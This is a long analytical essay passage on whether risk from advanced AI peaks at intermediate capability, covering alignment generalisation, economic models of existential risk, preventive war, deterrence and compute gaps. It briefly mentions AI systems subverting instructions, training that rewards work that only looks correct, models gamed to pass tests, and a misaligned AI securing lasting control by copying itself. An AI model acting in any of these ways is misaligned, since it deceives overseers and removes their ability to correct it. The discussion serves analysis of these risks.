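*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that existing data, mostly from capability benchmarks, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. It proposes tracking measures such as how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds current evidence insufficient to predict the course of automated AI research and warns that an explosive acceleration may be hard to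 detect or rule out in advance. The claim that safety research falls furthest behind at middling levels of capability is therefore still a conjecture, though a reasonable one.

### Whether alignment training carries over

The tax can fall later only if lessons learned on weaker systems also work on stronger ones. Some results from 2026 are encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test built around fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped.

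When the same researchers trained a model directly on cases that resembled the test, its score on the test improved, but its behaviour in separate audits did not. A company that relied on the test alone would have thought it had solved the problem. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

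Kutasov and colleagues' success shows that good generalisation is possible, but Lindsey's assessment suggests that developers can't yet count on it. Both concern generalisation from one situation to another, whereas Cotton-Barratt's argument depends on safety methods carrying over from one level of capability to the next, including levels at which people can no longer judge the AI's work for themselves. Success across situations makes that somewhat more plausible, but a model could behave well in every situation its developers can think of and still behave differently once it has abilities that no earlier model had.

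Anthropic doesn't treat the question as settled. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), cites "uncertainties about alignment" as the reason to avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. The Decoder reports that the company is least certain whether alignment can be solved if AI takes over its own development completely. Anthropic fears that rare faults could then become more frequent and less well understood with each generation. In that case, the moderately superintelligent systems that Cotton-Barratt expects to do safety work would themselves be slightly misaligned, and the safety tax could rise at the stage where he expects it to fall.

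## Does the risk fall again once AI is very advanced?

Even if the safety tax falls as Cotton-Barratt expects, that will only give developers control of their own systems. Risk follows an inverted U only if the whole world becomes and remains safer once AI is very advanced, from war and terrorism as well as from AI itself.

The hope that the risk will fall again predates the current debate about AI. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined intelligent species on many planets gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some set limits on that power and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought humanity would survive its most dangerous period if people acted wisely over the next few centuries. Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, thinks of humanity as an immature agent that can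 still become prudent and patient.

These writers explain why risk is high now better than they explain why it should fall. If powerful technology is the cause, the same reasoning suggests that the danger will grow as technology becomes more powerful. The philosopher Thorstad (2022) makes this objection in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. The most developed answer comes from economics.

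### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that new technology makes the world more dangerous if nothing else changes. But it also makes people richer, and they expect richer people to pay more for safety. In their model, a planner for the whole world decides at each moment how much consumption to give up. The hazard is:

δ = δ̄ × *A*^α × *x*^β

- δ is the hazard per year, and δ̄ is a constant that sets its overall scale.
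- *A* is the level of technology, which is also the most that the world could consume.
- *x* is the share of *A* that the world does consume. It gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection.
- α is how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β is how strongly giving up consumption lowers it.

The risk can fall only if β is greater than α. Their simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2. With these values, doubling technology doubles the hazard if the world keeps consuming the same share, *x*. If it keeps consuming the same *amount* and puts the whole gain into safety, *x* halves and the hazard becomes 2 × (1/2)², or half of what it was. If β were smaller than α, the hazard would rise even if every gain went into safety.

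Whether the planner chooses to spend that much depends on another number, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1.5, someone who becomes twice as rich values another dollar about 65 percent less. Once the planner has started to give up consumption, the best policy balances the benefit of consuming slightly more against the risk it adds:

*C*^(1−γ) = β × δ × *v*

Here *C* is consumption and *v* is the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy. If γ is greater than 1, the left side shrinks as people get richer while *v* rises towards a ceiling, so the hazard δ has to shrink. If γ equals 1, the hazard falls too slowly, and if γ is less than 1, it levels off above zero, so catastrophe is eventually certain in both cases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as a central estimate of γ from the economic literature.

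In a poorer world with less dangerous technology, even the first sacrifice for safety isn't worth making, so the planner makes none and the hazard rises with technology. Over time, the hazard therefore follows an inverted U, called an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after a similar curve that economists have proposed for income and pollution.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, technology grows by 2 percent a year and today's hazard is about 0.1 percent a year. The hazard peaks at roughly 0.18 percent about 25 years from now, takes about another century to return to today's level, and in the long run halves only every 170 years or so. Humanity's chance of surviving for good is about 65 percent. Because the decline is so slow, more than nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative hazard comes after the peak, so a catastrophe is much more likely during the long decline than before it.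 Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the values to make the curve easy to see, so these dates are not forecasts.

Faster progress also lowers risk in the model, because it shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology and brings forward the day when people will pay for safety. A sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

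However, nothing in the model is specific to AI. If AI made the economy grow ten times as fast, the hazard's long-run decline would also be ten times as fast, but only because the planner adjusts policy instantly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves over time at a pace that doesn't depend on how fast technology advances. Suppose the hazard is multiplied by 1/(1 + *t*)² after *t* years. If technology grows in line with (1 + *t*)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows in line with (1 + *t*)^1.5, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and catastrophe is certain. This counterexample may be closer to the truth than the main model to the extent that safety depends on legislatures and treaties, which AI may not speed up much.

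### How steep the fall would have to be

Thorstad's test is stricter than whether risk follows an inverted U. He asks what would make it overwhelmingly important to reduce existential risk now, as Ord and others believe it is. Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century during the time of perils and then drops permanently to a lower level, and that every century humanity survives is equally valuable. The table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent.

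| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The value is very large only in the bottom left of the table, where the risk drops two-thousandfold within a couple of centuries. If the perils last longer, humanity probably won't survive them whatever anyone does this century. At a risk of 20 percent a century, the chance of surviving two centuries is 64 percent, but the chance of surviving ten is only 11 percent. And if the later risk is 1 percent a century, there is a 63 percent chance of a catastrophe in the ten thousand years after the perils end.

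Trammell and Aschenbrenner's curve falls too slowly to pass this test. With the values in their simulation, the hazard would take about 1,800 years after its peak to fall to 0.01 percent a century. Risk can follow an inverted U without falling that far or that fast, so Thorstad's argument doesn't rule out the middle being the most dangerous part. It does show that the risk at a far endpoint can be much lower than in the middle and still be too high for long-term safety.

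Thorstad also thinks the usual reasons for expecting a steep fall are weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how this would reduce the risk. Thorstad also considers greater unity. If a country with 5 percent of the world's population started to care about everyone instead of only its own people, it would have twenty times as much reason to reduce existential risk. The increase would be smaller for China and India, which each have more than 15 percent. A twentyfold increase is large but far short of two-thousandfold, and a stronger motive might not produce an equally large fall in risk.

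He considers the Kuznets curve probably the best argument for a time of perils, but has several objections to an earlier version by Aschenbrenner. One is that consumption causes the risk in that version, whereas most of the danger that worries people like Ord comes from technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. The current model avoids this objection by making the hazard depend directly on technology. His objection that safety technology can itself be dangerous still partly applies. For example, a system that could deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also steer one towards it.

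The most serious objection is that the world has no central planner. Every country benefits when one of them makes the world safer, so each would prefer to leave the cost to the others. Growiec and Prettner (2025) also note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a lack of coordination could prevent risk from falling again. When Aschenbrenner posted an early draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* online (leopold, 2019), a commenter objected that fear of rivals can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they become.

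Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of growth, but only some kinds of bad policy would prevent the hazard from falling. If the planner in their simulation counted only a fifth of the future's value, the hazard would peak later and be more than three times as high during the decline, but it would still fall at the same long-run rate. The hazard might not fall at all if the least careful country or company set the level of risk for everyone, because no amount of spending elsewhere would make up for its choices.

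### Would space settlement or superintelligence end the danger?

Some writers think humanity would be safer if it lived on many planets. Suppose each settlement has a 10 percent chance of being destroyed in a given century, independently of the others. The chance of losing all of them in the same century is 1 in 1,000 with three settlements and 1 in 10 billion with ten. If settlements kept multiplying, the risk of extinction could fall fast enough for humanity to survive indefinitely. But if there is also a 1 percent chance each century of an event that destroys every settlement at once, adding settlements can never bring the risk below 1 percent a century.

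Thorstad thinks the largest risks are of this second kind. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but by Ord's estimates natural disasters make up very little of the total risk. A superintelligence that had taken over the Earth would probably not leave a small colony on Mars alone. Distance might help more once people live around many stars, because a threat that can't travel faster than light could take years to arrive. But settlement on that scale is probably millennia away, and Thorstad's test requires the risk to fall within a few centuries. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, criticises Thorstad's position but agrees that dealing with one risk after another won't be enough. He suspects that humanity won't last without a "real game-changer".

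Advanced AI could greatly reduce other existential risks, and it could arrive much sooner. Bostrom has suggested that a single AI-based authority could manage all of them. Thorstad mentions this argument in a footnote but leaves it aside because it raises too many questions about AI to settle in one paper. His critique therefore doesn't address the most relevant reason here for expecting risk to fall.

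In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a superintelligence with good aims could solve some, but not all, of the problems that rapid progress creates. Some of those problems will arise before the superintelligence exists. Some solutions, such as an agreement to share power, are feasible only while several groups still hold power.

The size of the fall also depends on how much protection safety research provides, which Gan notes nobody has measured. In his scenario, without any new safety knowledge, the hazard from the most capable model would be about 57 times an acceptable level, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Fitting his model to the AI Futures Project's judgments, he estimates that each halving would take 2.9 months if the company devoted all its computing power to safety. If the research were a quarter as productive, each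 halving would take almost a year. The hazard in Gan's scenario falls because people learn how to make AI safe, and greater capability by itself only raises it.

### Attackers first, defenders later

There is a more specific reason to expect danger to peak in the middle, even if no one becomes wiser. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that in some kinds of conflict, growing investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. For example, small armies can't invade much territory. Larger ones can break through a thinly held border, but once both sides are large enough, the defender can hold the whole border in strength.

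Their other main example is the search for software vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker break into a program. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't already found and fixed it. When neither side searches much, attackers find almost nothing. When both sides search more, attackers find many flaws that defenders have missed. When both sides search very thoroughly, defenders have already fixed nearly everything that attackers find.

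Suppose an attacker and a defender independently find the same share *p* of a program's flaws. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender doesn't, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). This is the same curve as the product of grievance and opportunity in half-democratic states.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average | Chance of at least one |
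|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 2% |

These invented figures show that the risk can stay high until late, because an attacker needs only one flaw and defenders who find 90 percent of them are still at serious risk. The fall in risk also depends on people installing the fixes. When both sides find 99 percent of the flaws, an attacker can use almost all 20 flaws against a computer whose owner never updates it. The number of flaws also has to stay limited, which it won't if AI writes new programs faster than defenders can check them.

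Formal verification lets defenders do better than searching for flaws one at a time. A programmer writes a mathematical proof that a program can't fail in a specified way, and a computer checks each step. This used to be extremely slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes the company's project with its partner Theorem, in which Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix flaws it had found.

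This is good evidence that AI can bring some software close to the safe end of the table. For the properties it covers, a proof is better than a search that finds 99.9 percent of flaws, because it rules out all of them. But each proof covers only the property that someone chose to specify, under stated conditions. For one library for RISC-V processors, the proofs show that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error, but only when they run one task at a time on inputs up to a set size.

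A program can also be free of memory errors and still give the wrong person access to a file. A proof about a program's code would not stop an attacker who has stolen a password or tampered with the hardware. The 123 libraries are a tiny part of the software in use, and attackers can target the parts nobody has verified.

Whether other dangers follow the same curve is much less clear. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine has to go through trials and then reach billions of people. Formal verification doesn't solve the problem of misaligned AI, because nobody knows how to write "has good aims" as a property that a computer could check. Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument therefore supports an inverted U for some kinds of attack, most clearly cyberattacks.

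### Safe, or only stable?

Settled autocracies show why the frequency of disasters is not enough to judge the far endpoint of very advanced AI. In the forecasting model by Goldstone and colleagues, full autocracies such as North Korea had the lowest odds of civil war. That low risk is little evidence that people there live well, because it may mean only that the government has made resistance hopeless.

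Advanced AI could produce the same kind of peace everywhere. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, describes what Ord calls a "world in chains", in which a global totalitarian regime has no foreign enemies and uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. Ord counts this as an existential catastrophe because it would destroy humanity's prospects as permanently as extinction.

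AI could remove some of the usual reasons dictatorships collapse. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that the worst regimes of the twentieth century ended because they lost wars or because new leaders softened them after a dictator died. A world government would have no outside enemy to defeat it, and one run by AI wouldn't need new leaders.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that an institution could store an exact record of its founders' values, keep many copies and correct any errors in them. AI systems that held those values could run the institution without aging or changing their values. If it could also resist every rival, they think it could last for millions of years. A misaligned AI that had secured control could last about as long, since it could copy itself with the same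 aims and prevent anyone from changing them.

Such outcomes can make the risk of extinction appear to fall when nobody has become safer. Imagine many worlds that start out free. Each year, a free world has a 1 percent chance of extinction and a 2 percent chance of becoming a permanent despotism, with no further risk of extinction. After 50 years, 22 percent of the worlds are free, 52 percent are despotisms and 26 percent are extinct. The average yearly risk of extinction among the surviving worlds has dropped from 1 percent to 0.3 percent, but only because most of them have already suffered a different catastrophe, despotism. The yearly risk in each free world is still 1 percent.

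The formal models can leave this out too. Thorstad's basic model treats every existential catastrophe as extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also include permanent losses of welfare as complete as extinction, but a despotism whose subjects led poor but bearable lives might still count as survival. In either model, the risk curve could fall to zero whether or not the survivors were free.

Lock-in can be good. A permanent ban on engineered plagues could save many lives, and an order that protected people's rights would be better if nobody could overthrow it. But the single authority that Bostrom thinks could end the time of perils would need the same resistance to overthrow that would make a despotism permanent. Leaving people free to replace their rulers and correct mistakes reduces the danger of permanent despotism, but it also leaves some chance that they will replace good institutions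 with bad ones. A free society may therefore find it harder than a despotism to reduce its hazard to zero.

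## Does the approach to advanced AI make war between states more likely?

Before any single authority could keep the peace, rival states will have to get through years in which advanced AI might put one of them far ahead of the others. A state that expects to fall behind may start a preventive war, attacking while it still has a good chance of winning. Mansfield and Snyder traced the wars of half-democratic states largely to nationalist politics at home, but a preventive war can break out between two stable governments that would both rather not fight.

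### Why a promise isn't enough

War is destructive, so two states should both prefer to divide what they are disputing roughly as a war would divide it, and avoid the losses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is a commitment problem, like the one that makes a government's opponents doubt its promises when no court can enforce them. A rising state can promise to stay generous to a declining one, but once it is stronger it has no reason to keep its word. The declining state can foresee this and may prefer to fight now.

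Robert Powell gave a general condition for this in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). In a simple form, the declining state attacks if:

*d* × *M*₂ − *M*₁ > *S*

- *M*₁ is what the rising state could expect to get from a war this year, and *M*₂ is what it could expect from a war next year.
- *d* is how much a benefit next year is worth today.
- *S* is what a war would cost the two sides together.

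The rising state won't accept less than *M*₂ next year, because it could get that much by fighting. If the declining state keeps the peace, it can get at most the rest. It attacks today if war would give it more than that, even after the destruction.

Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields 10 units of benefit a year. If each year's benefits are worth 90 percent of the previous year's, the whole future of the territory is worth 100. A war would settle ownership for good and cost each side 10, so *S* is 20. The declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning this year but only 30 percent next year. The rising state's expected payoff from war is therefore *M*₁ = 30 − 10 = 20 this year and *M*₂ = 70 − 10 = 60 next year. The left side of the condition is 0.9 × 60 − 20 = 34, which is more than *S*, so the declining state attacks.

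The declining state gets 60 by attacking and at most 46 from peace, even if it takes the whole benefit this year. For peace to match war, the rising state would have to leave it about 56 of the 100 next year. The rising state would then keep only about 44, when it could get 60 by fighting. War therefore happens even though both sides know all this.

The table uses the same invented costs with different chances of winning.

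| Declining state's chance of winning this year | Next year | Left side of the condition | Result (war if above 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 34 | war |
| 50% | 10% | 32 | war |
| 70% | 65% | 2.5 | peace |
| 30% | 30% | −6 | peace |

The current balance of power has little effect on whether a state attacks. A state with an even chance of winning attacks for almost the same reason as one with a clear advantage, while a state that is weak and expects to stay equally weak gains nothing by attacking sooner. If the fall from 70 to 30 percent took eight years instead of one, the left side would never rise above 2.5 and there would be no war. The prospect of heavy losses also discourages attack. In the first row, if each side lost 25 by fighting instead of 10, the left side would be 35.5, which is less than the *S* of 50.

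### How likely is a preventive war over AI?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. The study is from RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work on defence. Its framework has four variables, quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025): how the balance of power is expected to shift, how well different preventive strategies would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

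The expected shift corresponds closely to the left side of Powell's condition, and the cost of attacking to part of the right side. The other two variables matter because an attack is pointless if the rival can rebuild in a few months, and because decline is much less frightening if the stronger rival is likely to be friendly. Clark adds that the risk falls if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, as in the eight-year version of the example above.

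Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low. They also found that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks more broadly.

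A state that already has AGI may be more likely to start a preventive war than a state trying to stop a rival from getting it, even though the state without AGI has more to fear. The state without AGI would have to attack with ordinary weapons, based on a guess about when a technology that doesn't exist yet will arrive. A state that has AGI knows what it stands to lose and may have better means of attack. If that is right, the risk of this kind of war is highest just after one state reaches AGI and before any other does. That is well inside the intermediate stage, but later than in the usual scenario, where a desperate state that has fallen behind bombs its rival's data centres just before a breakthrough. These are judgments about events with no precedent, however, and even a low probability of war between nuclear powers is serious.

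### Would a faster race be safer?

RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned a volume of papers on these risks, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Its contributors disagree about whether speed increases the risks or helps reduce them.

Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in the long, ambiguous period before AGI. She starts from Robert Jervis's security dilemma. When one state arms to protect itself, others can't tell whether it is preparing to defend or to attack, so they assume the worst and arm too. Some may decide to strike before they fall further behind. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

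Kreps thinks AI makes the dilemma worse because states can't easily measure each other's progress. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but progress in AI is hidden in data, code and private computing clusters, and companies with their own aims do most of the work. The longer the transition to AGI lasts, the more chances states have to misjudge each other. Once built, AGI could help by simulating the effects of a blockade or sanctions, so that rival governments at least started from similar forecasts.

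The proposal depends on openness as well as speed. Kreps assumes that governments can see published test results, the scale of training and similar signs of progress, though not the models themselves. She admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret could be at a disadvantage. If the race is fast and secret, the ambiguous period is shorter, but each misjudgment during it matters more.

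Powell's condition raises a harder problem for Kreps. In the example, neither state misunderstands anything, and only the faster shift causes war. The openness Kreps proposes is a plausible remedy for wars that come from ignorance, but when both sides can see the shift, it could bring on war by showing the declining state exactly how little time it has left.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks haste is the danger. He argues that developers can't yet make AI reliably safe because nobody can review all the data or fully understand the trained systems, and because training sometimes rewards a model for work that only looks correct. Companies cut corners because they benefit from being first. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did. By 2025, outside testers typically had days or weeks, whereas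 two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

Brundage expects competition to push armed forces the same way. One result could be a "flash war", in which each side's automated systems react to the other's faster than leaders can intervene, much as trading programs did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Another could be an attack by a state that thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. The Cold War rivals had years to build hotlines and work out what deterrence required, but he thinks AI could transform the strategic situation in weeks or months.

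His evidence of corner-cutting is good, but it comes from companies, and it is much less certain that similar behavior by states would lead to war. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident. But people gave the orders throughout that history, so it is only partly reassuring about automated forces. Whether a flash war can happen depends on how much authority governments give to machines.

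Kreps and Brundage also expected very different timelines. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Claude was leading a quarter of Anthropic's research and development by August 2026, so Brundage's forecast looks much closer to right. The ambiguous period that worries Kreps may therefore be fairly short, whether or not anyone tries to shorten it.

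### Can AI overturn nuclear deterrence?

Thirty years after his work on commitment problems, Fearon argued in a chapter of the same volume that AGI is unlikely to shift the balance of power enough to justify a preventive war, at least between nuclear states. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7 percent of America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

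A huge economy or an army of highly intelligent drones is therefore not enough to conquer a nuclear state. AGI would have to let an attacker either destroy all of the enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon doubts that AGI can do either.

A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at the same moment, and the attacker could not rehearse it under real conditions. The more steps that must go right, the more likely the strike is to fail. In a hypothetical example, a strike that depended on a thousand independent steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, would succeed completely only about 37 percent of the time. The defender can also add decoys and move its weapons at random, and even a very intelligent attacker could not predict those moves without more information.

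Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Fearon suggests that a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it is concerned about American missile defences.

Nuclear weapons affect both sides of Powell's condition. They make war enormously destructive, and they limit how much the rising state could gain from fighting, however rich it becomes. This is the best reason to accept Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that war is unlikely.

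The argument has limits, most of which Fearon acknowledges. Nuclear deterrence offers much less protection to states without nuclear weapons, and less to territory that a nuclear state values but wouldn't risk its cities for. Better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Even a modest threat to a country's nuclear forces could set off a costly arms race, and in a severe crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike first. Fearon is more worried about individuals and small groups using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, which deterrence does little to prevent.

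He is also writing about what AGI could actually do, but a government that wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail would have the same motive to attack as one that was right.

### Sabotage as a way to keep the peace

An attack on an AI project could fall short of open war. Mueller lists missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers as possible methods. The smaller attacks are harder to deter because they require little from the attacker and the victim may not know whom to punish. No one would believe a threat of nuclear retaliation for an unexplained fire at a power station. So even if nuclear weapons prevent a major preventive war, they may still allow many smaller attacks, any of which could escalate.

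*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the vulnerability of AI projects to sabotage as a deterrent. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, states would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI. A state that expected this would have little reason to make the bid, so the sudden shift in power that leads to preventive war would not occur.

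For this to work, rivals have to notice the bid in time, stop it without setting off a larger war, and stop it again when the project is rebuilt. They also have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. Kreps's point about hidden progress applies here, because such a bid is harder to recognize than a nuclear attack. A company training a better coding assistant may look much like a state seeking superintelligence. A policy of sabotaging dangerous projects could then lead to attacks on ordinary ones.

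The threat must also be believable. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines the premise that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If Chinese leaders expect to lose less than that, risky sabotage makes less sense. Mueller thinks they might prefer to wait for the United States to reach AGI first and then copy it. They would then want to spy on American laboratories and keep them running.

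*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) had already assessed the proposal. Mueller's later chapter explains that retaliating in kind may not restrain a country that is losing the race, because the leader loses more if both sides' AI projects are wrecked. He also doubts that the United States could easily make its AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure anyone, because the industry is large, partly redundant and mostly in private hands.

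*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* accepts that the transition is dangerous but rejects threats of preventive war as the way to manage it, proposing mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller put more emphasis on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND in April 2026. Their strategy is meant to let the United States survive the transition whoever is ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it. The country would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons.

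MAIM and Rideout work against each other, because MAIM keeps the peace by leaving every leading project open to attack, while Rideout makes an attack less worthwhile. An advantage of Rideout is that no one has to detect a secret bid for dominance or decide when to strike. It also directly addresses the fear of decline, since a state that can withstand whatever its rival builds has less reason to attack first.

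But protecting the United States does little to reassure China, which might see a well-defended American project as one it could no longer stop. Rideout would make both countries safer only if China could ride out the transition too. It would also take time and money, and American companies might resist paying for spare capacity and protection that slowed them down.

### How far ahead is the United States?

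The United States has a very large lead in the computing power that advanced AI needs. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

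The gap in capacity between the world's largest AI data centre and Huawei's Horinger site may widen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. According to Epoch AI, the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest site would have about 35 times Horinger's capacity by early 2028, compared with 14 times now.

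Chip production is similarly unbalanced. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to ease considerably by 2028. But it also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period.

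American chip exports could narrow the gap much faster than Chinese factories can. According to the Council on Foreign Relations paper *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Theft could also close part of the gap. Brundage warns that leading companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated states from stealing their models, although a thief would still need computing power to run them.

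A large lead affects the likelihood of war mainly through what each side expects the lead to become. The lead alone gives neither side a reason to attack this year rather than next. If the United States reached AGI first, its hardware advantage would probably prolong its monopoly, so it would have less reason to defend that monopoly by force in any given year. The same advantage makes a lasting American monopoly easier for China to imagine, which gives China more reason to try to prevent one.

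### What leaders expect from the next level

The most important quantity in Powell's condition is the rising state's strength next year, which nobody can observe, so leaders have to guess it. If the declining state in the first example would have had a 65 percent chance of winning next year, but its leaders expected 30 percent, they would start a war they had no reason to fight.

According to the RAND study, as quoted in Import AI, a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first mover. Mueller similarly argues that deterrence depends less on the actual rate of progress towards AGI, or even on what AGI turns out to do, than on what decision-makers believe about them. He mentions Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of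 strategic desperation.

Uncertainty can also discourage leaders from going to war. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an English summary reposted under a Spanish title, points out that uncertainty could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also deter leaders from taking great risks when they don't know how large or close the danger is. A leader who thinks AGI might be harmless, or ten years away, has good reason to wait.

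Beliefs also affect how fast the balance of power actually changes. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to safety. When both think the benefit of being first outweighs the risks of haste, both are more likely to accelerate, even though they might be better off if neither did. A belief that AGI will transform the balance of power can therefore help produce the rapid shift that makes a preventive attack tempting.

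Clark notes that government advisers need to explain how powerful AI may become so that leaders can prepare for it, but doing so may also make those leaders more willing to attack. Mueller advises the country in the lead not to oversell the military value of AGI, but concedes that the US government has little influence over how AGI is portrayed compared with companies that need to attract investors.

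The danger of preventive war depends more directly on how leaders expect the balance of power to change than on how capable AI already is. AI's current capability also matters, because it shapes what leaders believe and gives them new means of attack. The danger should be low while nobody expects AI to alter the balance, and low again once the balance has stopped changing, which would produce an inverted U over time. The peak could come while AI is still quite weak, if leaders are convinced that a decisive leap is close. If every new generation of AI seemed likely to bring another such leap, the danger could persist long after AI had become superintelligent.

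## Could AI weaken existing institutions before new ones are accepted?

Nuclear deterrence does nothing to stop someone from seizing power inside a country, where the main protection is that rulers need other people's help. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to clear the streets, officials to carry out the orders and workers to keep the electricity on. The soldiers can refuse, the officials can leak the plan and the workers can strike. Governments also need people to pay taxes, which gives taxpayers some influence over what governments do.

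AI could take over many of these jobs while constitutions and laws are still written for people doing them. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Samuel Hammond warned that even if intermediate AI causes no catastrophe itself, it may make a later one more likely by "upending the very institutions we'll need". If he is right, the damage to institutions happens at the intermediate stage but the catastrophe may begin later, so the hazard itself doesn't have to peak at that stage.

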